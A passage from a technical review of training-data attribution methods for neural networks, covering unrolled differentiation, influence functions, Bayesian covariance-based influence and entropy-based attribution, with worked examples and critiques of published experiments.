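Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$, $B$ is the batch size, $\eta_t$ is the step size and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss. The number $b_t$ is 1 if the batch contains $z_j$ and 0 otherwise. The response starts at zero, because the initial weights do not depend on the data. (Mlodozeniec and colleagues print $1/B$ in place of $n/B$ and still divide by $n$ at the end, which counts that factor twice. The version here agrees with their theorem.)

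Each time $z_j$ comes up, ordinary training moves the parameters down its gradient. Giving $z_j$ less weight leaves them slightly further up, and the last term is this push. The term $(I-\eta_tH_t)v_t$ carries earlier pushes forward. With plain gradient descent at a step size of 0.03, a push in a direction of curvature 1 shrinks to about 5 per cent of its size after 100 more steps. In a nearly flat direction, with curvature 0.01, 97 per cent of it remains. Where the curvature is negative, the push grows.

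In the Gaussian example, where the curvature is 1, the response $v$ settles at $\bar y-y_j$. With $n=150$ and a measurement $2\sigma$ above the average, the predicted shift is $v/n=-0.0133\sigma$, and the exact shift is $-0.0134\sigma$.

The recursion needs no stored history, so its memory use stays constant however long training lasts. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps. A program can compute $H_tv_t$ directly, without writing out the Hessian. For an optimiser that keeps internal state, such as momentum or Adam, the recursion must also track the derivative of that state.

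But each training example needs its own response, which has one number for every parameter in the network. For the small convolutional network of Nguyen and colleagues, that means about 34 million numbers for 150 MNIST images, and it would mean 13.5 billion for 60,000.

One can instead run the calculation backwards from a single test output, which gives that output's sensitivity to the weights of all the training examples at once. This sensitivity is called a metagradient, and the MAGIC method of Ilyas and Engstrom is based on it. On CIFAR-10, applying MAGIC to one test image takes three to five times as much compute as training the network. If that ratio held for MNIST, explaining the 6 with 50 seeds would take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs, while retraining 50 times without each of the 150 images would take 7,500 runs. However, the backward calculation must be repeated for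 every test image. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses this by treating the metagradients of many test inputs as the rows of one matrix and aims to recover them together.

### From responses to a predicted distribution

The full procedure is short:

1. Train $K$ networks on all the data with different seeds, and compute the response $v^{(k)}$ of each to downweighting $z_j$.
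2. Record each network's output, $x_k=m(\theta^{(k)})$.
3. Shift each output to $y_k=x_k+\tfrac1n\nabla m(\theta^{(k)})^\top v^{(k)}$. The results stand in for the outputs of $K$ networks trained without $z_j$.
4. Compare the two sets using the chosen $\Delta$.

The method couples each shifted network to its original by giving both the same initial weights and batches. If $z_j$ has no effect on any network, the two sets are identical and every version of the influence is exactly zero. This avoids the chance gap of 0.3 standard deviations between independent sets. The remaining uncertainty is in how the shift varies between seeds.

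Mlodozeniec and colleagues claim only that the shifted networks, taken together, are distributed like retrained ones. An individual shifted network does not predict the result of retraining with the same seed, since that run may end in a different low-loss region.

To test this, they trained 50 networks on the concrete-strength data, then retrained them without a random tenth of the data. The predicted outputs were closer to the retrained outputs than the original outputs were, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance. The predicted shifts were therefore in the right direction, though assuming no change is a weak baseline.

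They base their reply that leave-one-out is noisy and not broken on evidence from single removals, which covers four training examples and one test input, with 500 seeds each. Correlations over so few removals are unreliable, since four pairs of unrelated numbers have a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in twenty.

### How this differs from running an estimator on several seeds

The mean of the shifted outputs minus the mean of the original outputs equals the average score over the networks. So when Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged influence functions over 20 networks, they were already estimating mean influence, up to sign and scale.

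For anything beyond the mean, one must know which score belongs to which output. In this invented example, three networks have different losses on the 6, and removing either of two images shifts them:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| Without image A | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| Without image B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.24 |

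The scores are −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for image A, and 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for image B. They have the same mean and the same spread, and a t-test on either set would find nothing. Yet removing A makes the networks disagree more, and removing B makes them disagree less. If $s$ is the shift, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)=2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,s)+\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

The summaries that Nguyen and colleagues compared contain $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ but not the covariance, which decides whether the networks move apart or together.

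The scores must also be in the same units as the loss. Grad-Cos scores are cosines, so adding them to a loss makes no sense. Influence functions have the right units, but approximating the Hessian can make their size badly wrong. Such errors don't affect the linear datamodeling score, but they matter here. If the shifts are a hundred times too large, $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is much larger than the covariance, and removing almost any image appears to increase the variance.

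Mlodozeniec and colleagues had this problem with EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices. They corrected it with a single factor $\alpha$. Multiplying a vector by the Hessian and then by its inverse should return the same vector, so they chose the $\alpha$ that makes the approximate inverse come closest to doing this for the training examples' gradients. The correction raised the scores only slightly, but without it the predicted distributions did not look reasonable.

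### One list of images or ten

Whether influence functions describe a particular network or the distribution is partly an empirical question. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested it by pruning CIFAR-10 for a vision transformer. They trained ten networks with different seeds on all 50,000 images, then used influence functions to predict which 5,000 images they should remove to lower the validation loss most. In one version, they chose the images separately for each network and retrained it with its original seed. In the other, they averaged the scores over the ten networks and removed the same images for all of them.

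Both versions improved on training with all the data, and the shared list gave the larger gain in average test accuracy. If influence functions predicted perfectly how each seed would respond, a list made for one seed should do at least as well on that seed as a shared one. Influence functions therefore do not perfectly predict how single seeds respond.

The shared list averaged scores from ten networks, while each individual list used scores from one, so the shared scores would have been less noisy whatever they measured. The result therefore doesn't establish that influence functions estimate properties of the distribution. A sharper test would be to retrain each network on the lists made for the other nine. If a network gained no more from its own list than from the others, the scores would contain no useful information about its particular seed.

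### Influence functions as the limit of unrolling

An influence function uses only the final weights, so it takes far less computation than unrolled differentiation, which follows the whole training run. The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum, but a deep network's loss has many. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that unrolled differentiation leads to the same formula after long enough training, even with many minima.

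The recursion shows why. Averaged over batches, the factor $(n/B)b_t$ equals 1 and $H_t$ equals the full Hessian $H$. If the weights have stopped moving and the response has settled at $v$, then

$$v=(I-\eta H)v+\eta\nabla\ell_j\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Hv=\nabla\ell_j$$

When $H$ is invertible, the solution is $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j$, the influence function. When the minimum has flat directions, in which $H$ is zero, the equation leaves the response in those directions open. The theorem covers both cases. With probability one, any training run that converges to local minima has a response that approaches the set

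$$\big\{H(\theta^*)^{+}\nabla\ell_j(\theta^*)+v_{\text{flat}}\;:\;H(\theta^*)\,v_{\text{flat}}=0\big\}$$

where $\theta^*$ is a local minimum. The pseudoinverse $H^+$ inverts the Hessian in the curved directions and is zero in the flat ones. The flat part depends on the path that training took and may never settle.

The proof needs these assumptions:

- The Hessian and the gradient of $\ell_j$ are bounded and change smoothly (they are Lipschitz continuous).
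- The step sizes shrink so that $\sum_t\eta_t=\infty$ and $\sum_t\eta_t^2<\infty$. The steps can then carry the weights any distance, while the batch noise dies out.
- The weights and the response stay bounded.
- At every local minimum, $\nabla\ell_j$ has no component in the flat directions. Otherwise the pushes there would add up for ever.
- The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minima stay above some positive number.
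- Near the minima, smooth descent along the gradient converges uniformly, along paths that satisfy a bound on their length.

These conditions are much weaker than convexity, but real training breaks several of them. A step size of $1/t$ satisfies the second condition, but a constant step size violates it, as does any run that stops after a fixed number of steps. Networks with the common ReLU activation have kinks, so their Hessian is discontinuous. When a network classifies every training image correctly, cross-entropy without weight decay keeps falling as the weights grow, so training has no minimum to converge to.

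If training ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some directions, the response should diverge. In practice, the non-convergence gap described earlier limits the formula more. Unrolling still gives a meaningful response when training stops early, which *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* lists as the main advantage of unrolling. It also accounts for batch order. An influence function cannot show whether an example mattered early or late, as Bae and colleagues point out in their paper on approximate unrolling. If training has two stages, an influence function assumes that the final weights are optimal for the data of both.

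To check the theorem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used a smaller concrete-strength network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, whose exact Hessian they could compute. They predicted the change in output on 103 test points both by unrolling and with influence functions. The correlation between the two predictions rose to 0.9 during training and was higher for smaller step sizes, as the theory implies. Deleting the flat part of the response hardly affected the predictions, because the outputs barely changed with movement in flat directions.

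This supports the theorem on a network with fewer than 5,000 parameters. But it compares two estimators with each other, so it can't show whether either predicts retraining.

### Moving one distribution onto another

The second theorem leaves training aside and starts from a Boltzmann distribution, which gives weights with a low loss more probability:

$$p_\epsilon^\beta(\theta)\propto\exp\!\big(-\beta\,[\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(\theta)-\epsilon\,\ell_j(\theta)]\big)$$

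Here $\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}$ is the average training loss and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around the lowest points of the loss. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the prior is flat, and $\beta=n$, then $\epsilon=0$ gives the posterior on all the data and $\epsilon=1/n$ gives exactly the posterior without $z_j$. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise, converges to a Boltzmann distribution.

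Suppose one draws $\theta$ from the original distribution and moves it to $\theta+\epsilon\,v(\theta)$. Which rule $v$ brings the moved draws closest to the distribution for the reduced data? Mlodozeniec and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree, and take the limit of low temperature:

$$\mathcal F(v,\epsilon)=\lim_{\beta\to\infty}\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{moved draws}\,\big\|\,p_\epsilon^\beta\big)$$

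They prove that rules equal to the influence function at the global minima are the best. For any other rule $v'$ of the same smooth, bounded kind, $\mathcal F(v,\epsilon)\le\mathcal F(v',\epsilon)$ once $\epsilon$ is small enough. The reason is that, at low temperature, only the loss after the move matters. Expanding that loss around a minimum leaves one term that depends on the rule:

$$\epsilon^2\Big(\tfrac12v^\top Hv-v^\top\nabla\ell_j\Big)$$

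This is smallest when $Hv=\nabla\ell_j$, the same equation as before.

The theorem assumes that the loss has a global minimum, that the first three derivatives of each example's loss are bounded, that the nonzero curvatures at the global minima are bounded away from zero, and that the Boltzmann distributions exist. It also assumes that $\ell_j$ has the same value at every global minimum. This last condition excludes the earlier case in which removing an image tripled the weight of one valley relative to another. The condition holds when every best-fitting network fits $z_j$ perfectly, but then the gradient of $\ell_j$ is usually zero, and so is the influence function.

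The order of the limits also matters. The temperature goes to zero first, with $\epsilon$ fixed, so the spread within a valley becomes negligible compared with the shift. In the Gaussian example, the spread is much larger than the shift, but the influence function still works because removing a measurement hardly changes the posterior's width. The theorem does not guarantee this for a network at an ordinary temperature.

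### Runs that switch valleys

Both theorems describe how networks move within the valleys they already occupy, but removing an image can also change how many runs end in each valley. If one run in a hundred switches from a valley where the loss on the 6 is 0.2 to one where it is 0.6, the mean loss rises by 0.004 even if neither valley moves. Movement within the valleys may change the mean loss by no more than that.

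Making the removal smaller does not help, because the effects of local shifts and of switching between valleys shrink in proportion. Local shifts can predict the retrained distribution well only if switching is rare or if about as many similar runs enter each valley as leave it. The second possibility makes the distributional view attractive, because a method can then predict the whole set of runs correctly even if it is wrong about where each seed goes.

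In a run of finite length, a seed close to the boundary between valleys has an enormous response, since a tiny change would send it into a different valley. Unrolled differentiation would include this switching if averaged over enough seeds, but a sample of 50 may contain no such seed. Influence functions leave out the switching.

Kwok and colleagues found that this kind of divergence is less likely in wider and shallower networks, and when the step size rises gradually at the start of training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran their concrete and MNIST tests under favourable conditions, because the networks are shallow and the step size rises gradually over the first 5 or 10 per cent of training.

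### Large removals and long runs

A response is a derivative, so it is accurate only for small changes. In the Gaussian example, the predicted shift is 10 per cent too small when a tenth of the measurements are removed, and half the true size when half are removed. A Newton step corrects this error exactly in this example by recomputing the curvature from the remaining data. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives error bounds for both methods in convex models. For logistic regression with bell-shaped inputs, the bounds have nearly the correct size and explain why the Newton step is sometimes much more accurate. Influence functions can therefore be inaccurate for group removals even when the loss has a single minimum and there is no training noise.

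Training length is a separate difficulty. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines methods that follow the training path with first-order approximations, but it does not examine MAGIC. The largest error came from formulas that did not match the optimiser, and a version written for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, reduced it. The error from the approximation itself depended on the learning rate and the number of steps.

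The most direct test on language models is *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. It used MAGIC to score blocks of training text by their effect on the loss on unseen arithmetic problems. Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the quantity that the calculation carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, a total factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7 per cent of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but their rank correlations with the results of retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. With 12 retrained subsets per seed, neither differs clearly from zero.

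A perturbed network need not diverge from the original as fast as this derivative grows. When Kwok and colleagues perturbed a copy of a network, its distance from the original did not grow exponentially over training. The derivative at $\epsilon=0$ can therefore be correct and still greatly overestimate the effect of removing a whole block.

Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. In the larger model, Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints, attributed only the next 100 steps, and reached median rank correlations of at least 0.86 in all four stretches they tried. Grad-Dot scores from a single checkpoint were almost useless on the same retrained models. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when the stretch was lengthened to 400 steps, although the batch size also changed.

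Even accurate scores for one run were poor predictors of the scores for another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks under different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. The blocks could still differ in their mean influence across runs. If single runs have a correlation of 0.05, two separate 10-run averages would have a correlation of about 0.34, and two 50-run averages about 0.72. If the true correlation is zero, no amount of averaging would produce a ranking that holds for new seeds.

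Patterns across types of text were more stable from run to run. Worked examples and basic arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks and the most harmful 5 per cent as in the training data. The helpful and harmful scores within each of these types nearly cancelled, so the type's average score was close to zero. Yet when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training for eight passes through the data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after deleting the same amount of text at random.

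## Scores computed from the posterior around one trained model

The methods described so far calculate how far each trained network would shift if a training image counted for less. Another approach keeps the networks fixed and calculates how the posterior would redistribute its probability among them. Giving an image less weight makes networks that fit it badly more plausible. If those networks also have a high loss on the misread 6, the average loss on the 6 rises, so the image was helping. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases an attribution method on this idea.

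### The covariance identity

Give each training example $z_i$ a weight $w_i$ in the posterior. If $\ell_i(\theta)$ is its loss and $\varphi(\theta)$ is the prior, then

$$p_w(\theta)\propto\varphi(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\Big)$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting $w_j=0$ removes $z_j$. The posterior average of a quantity $m(\theta)$, such as the loss on the 6, is a ratio of two integrals:

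$$\mathbb{E}_w[m]=\frac{\int m\,\varphi\,e^{-\sum_i w_i\ell_i}\,d\theta}{\int \varphi\,e^{-\sum_i w_i\ell_i}\,d\theta}$$

Differentiating either integral with respect to $w_j$ multiplies its integrand by $-\ell_j$. With all weights at 1, the quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_w[m]}{\partial w_j}=-\mathbb{E}[m\,\ell_j]+\mathbb{E}[m]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_j]=-\mathrm{Cov}(m,\ell_j)$$

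This derivative is the Bayesian influence function. The only technical requirement is being able to differentiate inside the integral. Removing $z_j$ lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in $m$ is the covariance itself. When $m$ is the loss on the 6, a helpful image has a positive covariance.

The Gaussian example confirms the identity. Write $\theta=\bar y+e$, where $e$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The loss on a measurement that lies $r$ above the average is $(r-e)^2/2\sigma^2$, and its covariance with $\theta$ is

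$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(e,\ \frac{r^2-2re+e^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)=-\frac{r}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(e)=-\frac rn$$

The squared term contributes nothing because the bell curve is symmetric. We can also differentiate the centre of the weighted posterior, $\sum_i w_iy_i/\sum_i w_i$, directly with respect to $w_j$, which gives $r/n$, or minus the covariance. The predicted shift on removal is therefore $-r/n$, which matches the result from unrolled differentiation.

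Estimating the covariance to a t-value of 2 takes about eight draws from one posterior here, whereas comparing independent draws from two posteriors took about 300 per side. But this model has only one parameter, so the loss on the measurement and the quantity of interest are almost perfectly correlated. In a network with many parameters, two losses may have a correlation of only 0.05, and a t-value of 2 then takes about 1,600 independent draws.

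The covariance over the full posterior also includes the effect of probability moving between valleys of the loss. In the earlier example of two valleys with equal mass, removing $z_j$ raised the average loss on the 6 by 0.10. The covariance across the two valleys is 0.11, even though neither valley moves.

### The Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife

Statisticians knew this identity long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017) prove a general version in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* and trace variants back to 1986. They use the identity to measure how strongly a conclusion depends on the prior or the model. *poscosea* (2026) applies it to the weights of individual observations.

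Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, use the same covariances to ask how much a posterior average would have varied if someone had collected a different random sample. One of their cases is a model that predicted the 2016 US presidential election from polls: would the prediction have changed much if the pollsters had reached other people? The usual answer is the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and refits the model each time. Giordano and Broderick compute a score for each observation from a single set of posterior draws,

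$$\psi_j=-n\,\mathrm{Cov}(m,\ell_j)$$

and divide the variance of these scores by $n$. In the Gaussian example, $\psi_j$ is the distance of measurement $j$ from the average, so the result is the actual variance of the measurements divided by $n$. That is correct even if the model assumes the wrong $\sigma$, whereas the posterior's own variance would then be wrong.

Giordano and Broderick prove that the method converges to the right variance when the number of parameters stays fixed and the posterior approaches a bell curve. When the number of parameters grows with the data, the method generally does not converge to the right variance, though the error may be small. Neither result covers deep networks.

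*W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) studies the matrix of covariances between the log-likelihoods of all pairs of observations. Apart from the sign, this is the matrix of Bayesian influences between training examples. Iba also gives a second-order formula, which averages the product of the deviations of $m$ and two log-likelihoods from their means. It estimates how much the effect of removing two observations together differs from the sum of their separate effects. This could help with duplicated images, but Kreer and colleagues use only the first-order scores.

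### Sampling near one model

Nobody can sample the full posterior of a deep network, and an engineer often wants to explain one particular model anyway. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a bell curve around the trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$p_\gamma(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)-\frac\gamma2\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\Big)$$

They sample from this local posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh introduced in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2011). Each step is

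$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac\eta2\Big(\frac{n\beta}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch }t}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)+\gamma(\theta_t-\hat\theta)\Big)+\sqrt\eta\,u_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $B$ is the batch size, and $u_t$ is a vector of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The first term in the bracket moves the parameters towards a lower training loss, the second pulls them back towards $\hat\theta$, and the noise scatters them.

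1. Start several independent chains at $\hat\theta$.
2. At each step of a chain, record the loss on every training and test example of interest, then update the parameters.
3. Discard the first steps of each chain if desired (the burn-in).
4. Pool the records and compute the covariance between each training loss and each test loss.

Recording a loss takes only a forward pass, so the method never computes a gradient for each example or inverts a Hessian.

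Lowering the inverse temperature $\beta$ lets the chain move into regions with a higher training loss. The product $n\beta$ acts like the number of training examples. Kreer and colleagues set it to 200 in their CIFAR-10 experiment, although the training set has 47,500 images. Raising $\gamma$ keeps the chain closer to the trained model.

The two settings together determine what the scores measure. If $\hat\theta$ is a minimum and the local posterior is close to a bell curve, then

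$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_j,\ell)\approx\frac1{n\beta}\,\nabla\ell^\top\Big(H+\frac{\gamma}{n\beta}I\Big)^{-1}\nabla\ell_j$$

where $\ell$ is the test loss, $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is an influence function with damping $\gamma/n\beta$. The full covariance also contains terms that depend on the curvature of the two losses, which an ordinary influence function leaves out. (When $\beta$ is not 1, one must multiply the covariance by $\beta$ to predict a change in loss. This does not affect rankings.)

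The table lists the settings for Kreer and colleagues' main experiments. Pythia is a family of open language models, and Inception-v1 classifies photographs. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Experiment | Chains × draws | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 4 × 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Pythia-14M, fine-tuning | 4 × 300 | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |
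| Pythia, speed comparison | 4 × 500 | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Pythia-2.8B, word relationships | 5 × 1,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| Inception-v1, ImageNet | 15 × 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

Strong damping brings the scores close to Grad-Dot, and a damping of 50 could exceed the curvature in most directions of the CIFAR-10 network. The EK-FAC scores in the same experiment used a damping of $10^{-8}$.

Kreer and colleagues suggest that temperature sets the resolution of the scores. For a photograph of a lemon, their method and EK-FAC gave conflicting results on whether pictures of oranges helped or harmed. Both results could be right, because oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. Varying the temperature would test this explanation, but they leave that test for later work.

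The scores describe the neighbourhood of $\hat\theta$, not the training run that led to it. An image never used in training still has a loss at every draw, so its loss also has a covariance with the loss on the 6. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) addresses this point because it computes the scores at successive checkpoints, and the early ones come before training has used all the data. It also divides each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses. The resulting correlations are more stable over training, but they are no longer in units of loss.

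### One number per pair

For a given training image and test image, the method returns a single covariance between their losses. The losses vary across draws, but this doesn't give a distribution of attributions, because each draw contributes only a product of two deviations from the mean, and only the average over draws can be interpreted as an influence. The covariance therefore can't replace the attribution distribution of Nguyen and colleagues, who would also ask how often removing the training image raises the loss on the 6.

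Kreer and colleagues describe their method as a special case of the framework of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, one that predicts only a shift in the mean. One could also use the same draws to predict a change in variance, because the derivative of the variance of $m$ with respect to $w_j$ is minus the covariance between $\ell_j$ and the squared deviation of $m$. This estimate would be noisier and would still cover only networks close to $\hat\theta$.

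The local version leaves out variation between seeds. A second network trained from a new seed has its own neighbourhood and its own scores. The full covariance over several valleys is the average covariance within them plus the covariance between their mean losses. Averaging the local scores of ten networks still leaves out the covariance between mean losses, which accounted for all of the 0.11 in the example with two valleys.

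An engineer can still put error bars on a score if it is clear which variation they include. One kind covers the error from using a finite number of draws. Like checkpoints from one training run, successive draws are not independent. With the update rule above and a step size of $10^{-5}$, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, each step removes only 5 per cent of the displacement in a flat direction. By this calculation, the 400 draws give about as much information as 20 independent ones for estimating a covariance, so a correlation between two losses has a standard error of about 0.22. Variants that rescale the step for each weight may do better, and Kreer and colleagues found that they gave good results over a wider range of settings.

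For a more direct check, the engineer computes the score separately from each of the four chains. Dividing the standard deviation of the four scores by two gives the standard error of their average. This standard error does not account for any bias that the chains share. They all start at $\hat\theta$, and the CIFAR-10 experiment discards no early draws. As a chain leaves a minimum, the losses on most images rise together, which adds positive covariance to most pairs in every chain.

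Repeating the whole pipeline with new seeds captures the variation between trained networks. Kreer and colleagues did this five times for CIFAR-10 but report the variation in the linear datamodeling score, not in the scores of individual pairs. To tell whether a particular image reliably affects the 6, one would have to compare its scores across the five networks.

### Accuracy and speed

For CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters for eight epochs, then computed scores from that one network. In each repeat, they retrained the network from scratch for one epoch on each of 100 random subsets and compared the losses on all 10,000 test images with the losses predicted from the scores. They also varied how many training images they scored and what share of those images went into each subset.

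The Bayesian influence function matched EK-FAC within the margin of error. It did slightly better with small sets of training images and slightly worse with large ones. Both methods beat Grad-Dot and TRAK, although TRAK would probably have done better if its scores had been averaged over several networks. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small model.

Both methods' scores varied a lot between the five repeats but rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the linear datamodeling score is unreliable or influence functions miss the true effect of single examples. Chance in retraining could also explain the shared variation, since each subset had only one training run and both methods were tested against the same retrained networks.

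The usual metric ranks the subsets separately for each test image, but the formula that Kreer and colleagues print ranks the test images for each subset and averages over subsets. If their code does the same, a method could score well by predicting which test images are hard, even if it could not predict how the loss on any one image changes between subsets. The parity with EK-FAC would then be weaker evidence about attribution.

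The method did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of 4,096 passages from Wikipedia and predicted the losses on 256 other passages:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.198 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 |

The score of 0.110 is the best from a wide search over settings, so a user without retrained models to tune against would probably get a lower one. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to the sampling. The damping of 62.5 supports this explanation, because accurate sampling with such strong damping should give scores close to those of Grad-Dot, which did much better. However, they sampled only the attention weights, which may also have lowered the score.

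The advantage in speed appears with larger models. Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training sequences against 18 test prompts on Pythia models of increasing size. On the largest, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, their method was about two orders of magnitude faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. Most of EK-FAC's time went into fitting its approximation of the Hessian, which users can save and reuse. The Bayesian method has no fitting step, but with 2,000 draws, each additional training sequence requires another 2,000 forward passes. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* describes the Bayesian method as scaling better with model size but worse with dataset size.

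Retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute, so the comparison measures speed and not accuracy. For one test prompt on Pythia-2.8B, neither method's top-ranked passages were recognisably relevant. The posterior method's scores between single words made more sense, linking "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". It computes the scores for all such pairs from the same draws, which would be impractical with EK-FAC.

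### Does the sampler reach the local posterior?

Kreer and colleagues concede that the accuracy of their scores depends on the sampling, and that the usual guarantees for Langevin sampling may not hold for deep networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that these guarantees generally require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly with the distance travelled. Even a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, breaks this condition, because its loss with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$. When the gradient grows faster than linearly, Langevin sampling with a fixed step size can diverge even with exact gradients. Some of Kreer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 chains did diverge at certain settings.

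Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. For these networks, theory gives the exact rate at which the volume of low-loss parameters around a minimum shrinks as the allowed loss falls. A version of Langevin sampling that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients estimated this rate most accurately. So samplers can measure a real property of the neighbourhood of a minimum without a proof that they converge. But a sampler could estimate this rate correctly and still misestimate the covariance between two particular losses.

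The temperature and penalty are part of the definition of the local posterior, so different settings would give different scores even with perfect sampling. On CIFAR-10, the linear datamodeling score hardly changed with the settings as long as the chains converged after a burn-in of 100 steps, but on Pythia-14M the score was sensitive to them. Kreer and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the settings.

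### Attributing the uncertainty itself

Tailor and colleagues also use a posterior around one trained network, but to answer another question. They score a set of training examples $S$ by how much the entropy of the network's output $f_*$ on a test input rises when $S$ is missing:

$$\mathcal I(S)=\mathcal H[f_*\mid\mathcal D\setminus S]-\mathcal H[f_*\mid\mathcal D]$$

Entropy measures how uncertain the output is. Treating the network as linear in its parameters near $\hat\theta$ gives a distribution over outputs from a single trained network. This distribution is a Gaussian process, in which the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of the gradients of their outputs. The score is half the logarithm of the ratio of the variance without $S$ to the variance with it.

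In the Gaussian example, removing one measurement raises the posterior variance from $\sigma^2/150$ to $\sigma^2/149$. The score is $\tfrac12\ln(150/149)$, or 0.0033 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Every measurement gets this score, whether it is an extreme outlier or exactly average. The leave-one-out attribution, by contrast, is proportional to the measurement's distance $r$ from the average.

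The two scores share an ingredient. Let $c$ be the posterior covariance between the outputs on the training input and the test input, $v_*$ the variance of the test output, and $r_j$ the difference between the training label and its prediction. For a single example in a linear Gaussian model,

$$\text{shift in prediction}\approx-\frac{r_j\,c}{\sigma^2},\qquad \text{rise in entropy}\approx\frac{c^2}{2\sigma^2v_*}$$

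Only the first formula uses the label. A given network would therefore give an untidy 6 the same entropy score whether it is labelled 6 or 5. The score also has no sign, so an engineer can't use it to tell whether the image caused the mistake.

Unlike Nguyen and colleagues, who study how uncertain an attribution is, Tailor and colleagues attribute a prediction's uncertainty to the training data. Their score is a single number computed from a single network, so it would also vary between seeds.

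Entropy has the advantage of applying naturally to groups of examples. Adding up separate scores counts duplicated images twice, whereas with entropy the second copy reduces the uncertainty much less once the set contains the first. Finding the best set by this measure is hard, so Tailor and colleagues also use a simpler score, the fall in entropy from training on $S$ alone. Greedily choosing one example at a time then achieves at least 63 per cent of the largest possible fall.

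In one test, they added small patterns to 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels, so that the network misclassified any test image with such a pattern. For each of these test images, they searched for the 50 training images responsible. The entropy score placed all of them in its top 50, while EK-FAC found 6 per cent and TRAK 1 per cent. But comparing images by their features in the network's last hidden layer found 98.5 per cent, so the test mainly measures how well a method recognises similar images.

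Choosing training data was a harder test. A network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images classified 35.3 per cent of test images correctly when the training images were chosen using the simpler entropy score, 30.8 per cent when they were chosen at random, and 23.2 per cent when they were chosen using EK-FAC. Much of EK-FAC's deficit came from selecting too many images of some classes. Requiring equal numbers from each class improved its result considerably, but the entropy score still did better.

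## Hypothesis tests from a single training run

Suppose a coin toss decides whether to leave one image out of the training data, and an engineer sees only the trained network's loss on the misread 6. The image matters if the engineer can usually tell from the loss whether it was in the data. If the engineer's guesses are no better than chance, training noise hides any effect the image has. Panda and colleagues define influence this way and call it f-influence. Their algorithm, f-INE, estimates it from one training run instead of hundreds.

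### Two kinds of error

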